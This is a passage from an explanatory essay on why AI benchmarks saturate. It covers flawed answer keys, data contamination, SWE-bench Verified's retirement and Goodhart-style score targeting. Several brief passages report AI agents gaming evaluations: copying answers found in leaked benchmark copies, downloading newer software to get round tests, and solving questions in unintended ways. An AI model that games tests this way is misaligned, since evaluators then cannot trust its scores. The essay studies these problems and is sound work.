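Some of the repairs are debatable. One question concerned a way of speeding up language models in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because the hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. The original answer is reasonable for real hardware, so this looks more like an unclear question than a plain error.

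The repairs raised scores by 8 to 12 points. With scores still in the middle of the range, the seven models stayed in the same order, except for one tie that the repairs broke.

After the repairs, all seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the exam as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, got 43% of the repaired questions right and 29% overall. This would be expected if fairly easy questions had passed the filter only because their answer keys were wrong. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to suggest repairs, which may have moved some of the new answers towards what models tend to say.

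Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong. The exam's graders measure calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On the faulty questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% before the repairs to 28% after them.

These audits imply a ceiling well below 100%. If a perfect model got no credit on the faulty 26% of questions, it would score 74%. That estimate is probably too low, because some faults do not change the result. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20% on the faulty questions before the repairs and 50% after them, so before the repairs it got credit for about two-fifths of the faulty questions it could answer. If a perfect model also got credit for two-fifths of the faulty questions, the ceiling would be about 84%. The organizers' disagreement rate of 15.4% implies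 almost the same ceiling.

A reasonable estimate of the ceiling is therefore 75% to 85%, but the 689 unsettled questions could lower it. If a quarter of them have wrong answer keys, the ceiling falls by up to seven more percentage points.

### What the other selection rules leave out

Contributors also had to write questions with short, unambiguous answers, so that they could be graded automatically. A model, o3-mini, compares each final answer with the key. This rule excludes essays, long proofs, experimental designs and any other work for which two experts could give different and equally good answers. The grade also doesn't depend on how a model reached its answer. A model that makes an error in the last line of a long derivation gets the same zero as one that can't begin the problem, and a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning gets full credit. The rule probably favours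 some subjects too. Mathematics, which has plenty of hard questions with one short answer, makes up 41% of the exam, while the humanities and social sciences together make up 9%.

Each question also has to make sense without outside context. Its author has already identified the problem, chosen the relevant facts and worded the question precisely. In many jobs, this preparation is a large part of the work. An accountant may have to notice that a document is missing, and a lawyer may have to find out what a client really wants. A model's ability to do such things need not affect its score.

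Questions must also be difficult, typically requiring graduate-level expertise or very specialized knowledge. Each must have a known solution, which excludes unsolved research problems, so the exam cannot measure discovery. The difficulty requirement also excludes routine tasks, for which people care more about how often a model fails than about whether it can succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on easy, routine questions instead.

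The organizers also rejected questions that a simple web search could answer. Without this rule, the exam would partly have measured whether a model had read the right page. But the rule also pushes contributors towards obscure facts, such as the hummingbird's tendons, and excludes the ordinary work of finding published information. For safety reasons, they banned questions about weapons of mass destruction, so the exam does not directly measure one of the abilities that most worry governments.

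The organizers wrote that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research autonomously or has artificial general intelligence. The preprint adds that the exam may be the last academic one needed for models, but is "far from the last benchmark for AI".

### How far scores have risen

The most recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models. Other testers cover the earlier period:

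| Date | Leading model in the test | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | The organizers |
| By November 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | The organizers |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% (text only) | Zhai and colleagues |
| May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | Scale AI |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis |

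The dates refer to the results, and some of the models came out months earlier. Differences of a few points between testers may also reflect their settings, such as how long they let a model reason. In the *Nature* paper, accuracy rose with the length of a model's reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then fell. The fall may occur because models reason longest on the questions that are hardest for them, rather than because long reasoning does harm.

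All the scores in the table appear to come from models without tools. Artificial Analysis confirms this for a shorter version of the exam, but not on its results page for the full one. Scores from models that can search the web or run code belong in a separate series, because tools change the task. The organizers used search models from early 2025 to remove searchable questions, but newer agents can search much more thoroughly and may even find answers to the exam posted online.

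In the preprint, the organizers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, does not include this forecast. Without tools, the best score in the table was still 46.4% in May 2026 and had passed 50% by August. The MMLU forecasters, by contrast, had underestimated how quickly scores would rise.

Humanity's Last Exam was not saturated in October 2026. The top score of 61.4% was not clearly close to the ceiling, and the best models were not clearly too similar to tell apart. Claude Opus 5.5 led the next model, Claude Fable 5.1, by 2.3 points, slightly more than the smallest difference detectable on a test of this size, about 1.9 points. The best score had also risen by almost six points in about two months.

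With a ceiling of 74% to 84%, Claude Opus 5.5 was 13 to 23 points from the maximum at 61.4%, rather than 39, and had already earned 73% to 83% of the marks a perfect model could get. If scores kept rising at their late-summer pace, the best models would reach the ceiling in the first half of 2027, although scores usually rise more slowly as they get close. If many of the unsettled questions also have wrong answer keys, the exam may be only months from saturation.

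Some testers and developers have already moved away from the full exam. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed it among the company's legacy evaluations. The company's main index now uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did not include Humanity's Last Exam, according to the list of benchmarks in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. They did include Artificial Analysis's index, which gives HLE-Diamond a weight of 10%.

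## What changes once questions and answers are public

By mid-2025, people had uploaded unofficial copies of Humanity's Last Exam, answers included, to Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. Such copies can end up in a model's training data, as can paraphrases or discussions of the questions that reveal the answers. A model with a search tool can also find answers online during the test. Where researchers have managed to measure the effect of such leaks on scores, it has usually been a few percentage points.

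### Copies in the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, so it may come to reproduce a passage that appears often in its training data. If the passage contains a test question and its answer, the model can get the question right from memory. Suppose that a share c of the questions have leaked, and that the model gets a share m of those right. Without the leak it would get a share p of all questions right, and the leaked ones are no easier or harder than the rest. The leak then adds this much to the score:

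inflation = c(m − p)

If a tenth of the questions leak to a model that would otherwise score 40%, and it memorises them all, its score rises by 6 points. A model that would have scored 90% gains only 1 point.

Test-makers try to prevent this with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that they put in a benchmark's files. Developers can search for the string and leave out any document that contains it. This fails when someone copies the questions without the string. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports finding copies of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA after third parties had removed the string.

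Developers also look for overlap between tests and training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), about 21% of the reading test DROP overlapped with GPT-4's training data. The model scored 82.5 on the sample OpenAI checked and 82.8 on the part without overlap, so exposure seems to have made no difference. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination of between 1% and 47% on six multiple-choice tests. Contamination was associated with higher accuracy on ARC and HellaSwag but had little effect on MMLU.

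An overlap with the web is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that a model could have seen a question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports that 13.8% of MMLU is contaminated, based on a web search for 513 of the questions. The search flagged a question if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. It did not examine any model's training data. The method also misses paraphrases, so the share of questions available online in some form is probably higher.

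A more direct check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from a language model. They matched it to the original by the number of steps and the size of the answers. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they identified the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Other annotators solved about 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones.

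The most affected models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on the originals. Most models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap, while the leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original problems tended to have larger gaps, which points to memorisation, but this relationship explained only about a third of the variation in the gaps. Even models with large gaps could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

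Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models learn the skill whether or not they have seen the questions. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. An experiment in *JudgeAgent* (2025) deliberately trained models on a benchmark's own items. Their scores on those items rose much more than their scores on new follow-up questions.

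Newer models can do well on rewritten questions even after heavy exposure to the originals. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test of reading scientific charts, were in the training data despite the company's filters. Anthropic rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, as did a Google model and an OpenAI model. For MMMU-Pro, another test with many images in the training data, Anthropic could not write enough equivalent questions and left the results out.

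### Indirect leaks and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Searching training data for exact copies of test questions misses what a model has learned from discussion of them, but comparing scores can reveal more. *ConStat* (2024) distinguishes between models that do better only on a test's original wording, only on its particular questions, or on the whole benchmark than on other benchmarks of the same skill. It estimated that Yi-34B's 86% score on HellaSwag was about 6.5 points higher than its performance on similar questions would justify.

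Indirect leaks are hard to avoid when a benchmark reuses public work. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 public Python projects and the code from before the fix. Hidden software tests check the model's fix. The original fix, the discussion around it and the release notes were online before the benchmark existed.

OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, three to each, and published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. It became a standard measure of coding ability in model announcements. Progress later slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

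The company had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 tasks. In one, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

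Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%. To score higher, it would have to guess what the tests demand or already know it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, a detail found in the release notes. It could have learned this without seeing the benchmark.

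OpenAI also found evidence of direct copying. It used GPT-5 to question three models for up to 15 turns per task, to test what they could reproduce. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix to one task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another project's code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5 was given the answers, so a second model checked that its questions didn't reveal too much.

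The audit is strong evidence that flaws in the test caused many of the remaining failures, and that models from three companies had seen some of the answers. It doesn't establish how much seeing the answers raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model could reproduce. OpenAI's published evidence therefore doesn't fully support its claim that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real-world coding.

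Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview* had been unsure whether such a score was possible. Even if the model solved every other task, it must have passed about 50 of the 82 flawed ones. Memorisation is one explanation. But OpenAI had called the flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible, so some may have been passable for a model good at guessing what the original programmers would do.

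Anthropic tried to separate the two by having a Claude model compare each fix with the original and estimate the probability that the fix was memorised. It then dropped every task on which any model's attempt looked suspicious, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three versions of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points, so copying is unlikely to explain most of the lead. But the check would probably miss a model that remembered a parameter's name from release notes and wrote its own code around it.

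OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it soon had similar problems. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A model could still score above 70% without memorising answers, because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient. One outside comparison, *How good is Mythos?*, put Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro but only a month or two ahead on many other good benchmarks, and suggested that memorisation might explain some of the difference.

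### Answers found during the test

A model with web search can find test answers that its developer removed from the training data, as well as answers to tests newer than the model. Han and colleagues at Scale AI gave three of Perplexity's search agents the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. They recorded every page the agents retrieved, and counted a question as contaminated if one of the pages was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. About 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2% to 4% in GPQA were contaminated. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copied dataset and submitted that instead.

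Leaked questions might be easier than others for some unrelated reason. To rule this out, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same contaminated questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it lowers the score on the whole of Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point.

Leaks also come from sites other than Hugging Face. In another run, the agents could see only pages dated before each benchmark's release. Their scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with an unrestricted search, which suggests that later pages had helped, perhaps because they contained copies or commentary. But the scores were still well above those without any search, so information that predated the tests accounted for much of the benefit. The date filter was imperfect because it relied on the dates Perplexity had recorded for each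 page.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers to six medical tests across the wider web. They used a second model to judge whether a page gave away the answer. MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, had the worst leaks. Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba, found leaked answers to about 24% of the MedMCQA questions. It scored 87% overall and, by the study's counts, about 85% on the other questions. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the rest, leakage accounted for two or three of the 15 points that web search added.

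Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 medical questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The 4% figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its 20.8% on questions for which no suspicious web addresses came up. But they detected leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, so these could have added at most about two points.

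Agents can also find many answers without scoring much higher. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. It scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with search.

Coding agents may find answers without a search engine, for example by downloading a newer version of the software they have to fix. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, described such cases in November 2025. Its reviewers found two successful cases among 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, both by o3. Unsuccessful attempts to get round CAISI's tests were much more common.

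Anthropic found that a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved 11 questions in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of locating obscure facts online. It reran those questions with the leaks blocked, which gives the cleanest estimate of how much the leaks had raised the score. The agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and their overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

### Private, rotating and newly written tests

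Blocking known websites is the simplest defence against leaks during a test. For Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Anthropic blocks sites that discuss the questions, then has a model review the transcripts and marks an answer wrong if it came from such a source. New copies can appear faster than anyone can list them, so Han and colleagues recommend combining several filters.

Keeping the questions private protects against leaks through both training and search, as long as they stay secret. It also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key. The audits that found so many faults in Humanity's Last Exam were possible only because the questions were public. A private test isn't completely secret either, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

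Zhang and colleagues dealt with both problems when they kept GSM1k private. They held back some extra questions to detect a leak, and promised to publish everything in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. Temporary secrecy lets outsiders check the questions eventually, although by then the results may be of little interest.

Another option is to keep replacing the questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular refreshes and hidden subsets that rotate. A program can produce endless versions of a problem by changing its numbers, but these cover only a small part of what a person might ask. New questions must also be as difficult as the old ones. Otherwise a change in the score may come from the questions instead of the models, which is why so much work went into matching the difficulty of GSM1k's questions.

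Some tests use only material from after a model's training. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) compares questions about facts from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) applies the idea to search agents, using 335 human-written questions that go beyond what the models already know. On older tests, an agent can guess an answer from memory and search only to confirm it. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that more than half of the agents' queries came from their own reasoning rather than earlier search results, and that the agents used relevant evidence less than a third of the time.

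A test of this kind stays new to models only until developers train them on later data. Models that can search the web may also find the answers once someone has posted them, regardless of the test's date.

Scores would rise even if the questions stayed perfectly secret, because models also improve. Developers can also still train on similar tasks, because hiding the questions doesn't hide what kind of questions they are. This may partly explain why Akhtar and colleagues found no advantage for private tests, though they had only four to examine.

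### How much of the rise leaks can explain

On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score without tools rose from 8% to 61.4%. If memorisation accounted for the whole rise, the formula above implies that the best model had memorised about 58% of the answers. That is far more than the 3.4% of questions for which Han and colleagues found leaks, but their figure covers leaks through search, and more of the exam may have leaked into training data. Comparing scores on the public questions with scores on the organizers' private questions would be a better test of memorisation.

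Anthropic estimated how much of BrowseComp Mythos Preview had memorised by testing it without tools or reasoning before answering. The model still got 24% right, but some of those answers involved long deductions in the response itself. Counting only short responses gave 15.1%, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation. With tools, the model scored 86.9%. If it had memorised a random 15.1% of the questions, it would have scored about 85% without memorisation. In the worst case, where it had memorised only questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it would have scored about 72%.

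Results on new problems are harder to attribute to memorized answers. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended. Anthropic reports a score of 97.6% for that model and 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February, before the competition. There were only six problems, and two of the three AI judges were Anthropic models. The third judge, from Google, found no fault in 58 of Mythos Preview's 60 solutions. Neither model could have seen the problems in training, so the 55-point gain is strong evidence of a real improvement in this kind of mathematics.

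Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, attributes the waves of saturation mainly to jumps in ability, such as the arrival of reasoning models and working coding agents. GPQA fits this account. Its questions were released in late 2023, but Burnham estimates that the test lasted about two years, with a large jump in scores when o1 appeared. Leakage alone would not obviously explain a jump at that point.

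Leaks matter more when the best models have similar scores, because a few points can decide which one ranks first. The six-point rise on SWE-bench Verified in the months before OpenAI's announcement was small enough that exposure to the questions and answers could explain all of it.

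## What happens when developers aim at the score

A developer can raise a benchmark score without seeing the test questions, by training a model on the same kind of task or by testing many versions of the model and publishing only the best result. On some tests, this training has raised scores by far more than the few points researchers usually attribute to leaked answers.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

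The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about audits of British universities. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about social policy in the 1970s. He wrote that achievement tests can be good indicators of what pupils know when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value and distort teaching once the scores become the goal.

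Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities rather than coincidences. These regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. A test score may track broad ability well among models that were not trained for the test, but less well once developers start training for it.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a measure can fail when people optimize for it. The simplest, called regressional, requires only an imperfect measure. If a score equals ability plus random error, selecting the highest score also tends to select a large error. A company does this when it tests several versions of a model and releases the top scorer. The sign is that the same model scores lower on a fresh version of the test.

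In the extremal form, the link between score and ability changes at very high scores. Above a test's ceiling, for example, a model can raise its score only by reproducing mistakes in the answer key. One sign of this change is that further gains on the test no longer come with gains on other tests of the same skill.

The causal form occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking, after which their results on one test predict their results on another less well. Similarly, a model that practises choosing among the letters A to D may improve on MMLU without learning any new facts. Its advantage should shrink when the same questions appear in another format.

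In the adversarial form, someone acts on a measure because people with different aims rely on it. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version for human preference. They described the episode as a different reading of their policy rather than deliberate cheating, and then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry. A gap between the tested and released models' scores would reveal this kind of problem.

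### How a published test becomes a target

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores beside those of its competitors. Its engineers can predict which tests will be in the next table and check their progress on them throughout development. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives several examples of how this shapes training, none of which requires training on a test question. The makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text partly by comparing the benchmark results of different mixtures. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of the training text to look more like question answering.

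Reinforcement learning ties training to benchmarks more directly. A model attempts a task many times, a program grades each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. This requires a practice environment with a task, its materials, tools and an automatic grader. A benchmark has almost the same parts, so developers can use a published one as a design for practice environments. They can write these environments themselves, generate them with other models or buy them from data companies, which also sell tasks and worked solutions by paid experts.

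A dataset from October 2026 shows how developers can train a model for a benchmark's tasks without using its test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents. The developers compared each task with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. The benchmarks included three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line. This check can catch copied questions, but it leaves in tasks that train the same skills, because the dataset was built to teach those skills.

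### Do easily checked tasks always get solved?

The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025) that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicted that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, has made a similar claim about jobs. He says the best predictor of what ordinary software would automate was how easily the work could be specified, and for AI it is now how easily the work can be verified.

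Wei gives five conditions for a task to be easy to verify. People must agree on what a good solution is, checking one must take seconds, and it must be possible to check many at once. The check must also track quality closely, and it should rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Someone can propose a new diet quickly, but finding out whether it works takes years. Preparation can make a task easier to verify, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program.

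Wei's main evidence is that almost all popular benchmarks of the previous ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI had solved most of those benchmarks. But Wei thinks it is hard for a benchmark without these properties to become popular, which leaves very few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. The words "possible to solve" also make the prediction difficult to refute, because a defender can always say that an unsolved task is impossible or that AI will solve it later.

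Akhtar and colleagues compared 28 tests that had fixed answer formats, such as multiple choice, with 31 that had open-ended answers. They expected the fixed-format tests to saturate faster, but the format made little difference. This is weak evidence against Wei, because the two groups of tests differed in age and because an open-ended answer, such as a computer program, can still be easy to check.

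MirrorCode, a coding benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation group METR, also supports the claim. A model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation, without seeing the source code. It can run the original as often as it likes and compare the outputs, so it can always estimate its progress. Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, meant it to be very hard, but models had solved many of the early tasks before its release. In one, they recreated a text converter with about 16,000 lines of code in the original. Adamczewski guesses that this would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. When Epoch AI discussed the results in 2026, the best systems had still not finished the largest tasks, at around 100,000 lines, so size still mattered even when progress was easy to check.

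Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems could test the claim in another way. It consists of unsolved mathematics problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. No model can have memorised the answers, so a success would be good evidence for the claim. A failure would be weaker evidence against it, because some of the problems may be too hard for reasons unrelated to checking.

The test with the IKEA manual shows that models don't do well on every task that is easy to check. Its answers are step numbers, which anyone can check at once, but top models still did badly on it. Tasks that are easy to check are easy to train on, but someone still has to collect examples and do the training.

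*9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* argues that the label "hard to verify" covers very different problems. Some tasks may be hard to verify only because checking them is expensive, and one reader's comment predicts that AI will automate these much sooner than the rest. Wei's claim is most plausible as a forecast of where training will be easiest. It also explains why Goodhart's law applies so strongly to reinforcement learning. If the automatic grader accepts bad solutions or rejects good ones, a model trained on its grades gets better at earning high grades, but not always at doing the task.

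### How much practice on the task can add

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect of such practice on 56 language models with publicly available weights, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report the relevant training methods. They then compared accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K using this formula:

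accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing. Above c, accuracy rises with the logarithm of computation at a rate of α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of newer models after accounting for computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

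To test whether the newer models were simply better designed, the researchers gave all 56 models the same extra training before testing them again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, θ was small and not statistically significant on either test.

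They also recreated the gap by giving copies of the older models one round of practice and comparing them with the originals. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups received further practice, the difference disappeared again.

The newer models had become better at multiple-choice questions but had not necessarily gained knowledge. On ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, models are normally scored by the probability they assign to each possible answer, without the options listed as A to D. In that format, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. When they removed the lettered options from MMLU, the lead vanished. Memorising the questions would not produce this pattern.

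The adjustment changed rankings as well as scores. Models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one moved by 21 places. The measured improvement since November 2023 in the best accuracy for a given amount of computation shrank to about a sixth of its original size. Practice also made some apparent leaps in ability disappear. Older models had beaten chance on MMLU only from about 10²² training operations, but after 64,000 practice examples they did so from about 6 × 10²⁰.

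The comparison holds computation constant, while developers were using more of it, so these results do not mean that AI made almost no progress after 2023. The adjustment helps identify the best starting point for further training, but a customer who uses a model as sold cares how well it does the task, however it learned. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard the practice as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organizers allowed and athletes adopted. Their adjustment requires access to a model's weights and enough suitable training data, so outsiders often cannot apply it to the leading commercial models.

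### Publishing the best of many versions

Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, all equally good, and tests each with a standard error of 2 points. That is about the error for a score of 70% on 500 questions. Each version has a 6.7% chance of scoring at least 3 points too high. The chance that none of the ten does so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so half the time the best score will be at least 3 points too high. On average, it will be 3.1 points too high, and the error grows slowly as the company tests more versions:

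| Equal versions tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the best score | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

This assumes the errors are independent. If all the versions answer the same questions, they share some of the error, and the shared part can't raise one version's score above the others'. If half the variance is shared, the excess for ten versions falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points.

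Versions usually differ in quality too, and then selection does some good. If their true abilities also vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer among ten will beat the average version by about 4.4 points, of which about 2.2 reflect a real difference in ability.

Chatbot Arena became the best-known case of such selection. Its users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard assigns each model a strength, π, to fit the results under the Bradley–Terry formula:

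P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published Arena Score is a rescaled logarithm of this strength. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes against its rival, and a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions at once without having to publish every score. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard in the months before Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025. To see how much this could help a company, the researchers secretly entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

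Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that any company could test multiple versions, subject to capacity, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It also pointed out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap could be due to chance.

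That is correct, but a company exploits chance when it publishes only its highest score. The copies' error ranges of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 identical versions would look about 21 points too good. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5. The two figures are compatible because more votes make each score more precise.

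Singh and colleagues also simulated the gain, but their case is weaker here. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena, objects that the result depended entirely on how widely they spread the simulated scores. The note also says that finding a truly better version is part of a benchmark's purpose, and that only the part of the gain due to luck is a bias.

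Arena argues that this bias fades as users cast new votes after a model's release. If those votes are added to the old ones, 3,000 new votes would halve an 11-point bias from the first 3,000. For companies that had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. That should keep most of the bias from lasting, though a model gets much of its publicity in the first few days.

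New votes cannot correct the score of a model that has learned to please voters without improving in other ways. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well on the leaderboard. Companies with many entries also see more of the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models received 30% combined.

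To estimate how much training on Arena conversations helps, researchers trained three copies of a small model, with these conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, with another AI model as the judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. The three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, so the Arena data had not improved their general knowledge.

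Arena objects that the experiment doesn't show anything about gains on the live leaderboard, because ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that the correlation would hold for models trained to do well on one of them. Their more direct evidence is that 7.3% of prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Training on Arena data probably helps on the live leaderboard, by an unknown amount. It may also lead models to give answers that people prefer, which MMLU would not measure.

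### Does repeated use wear a test out?

Each score reveals a little about the answers, so developers can overfit even to a secret test if they use it often enough. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists this problem separately from overlap between training and test data, and credits Dwork and colleagues with the analysis.

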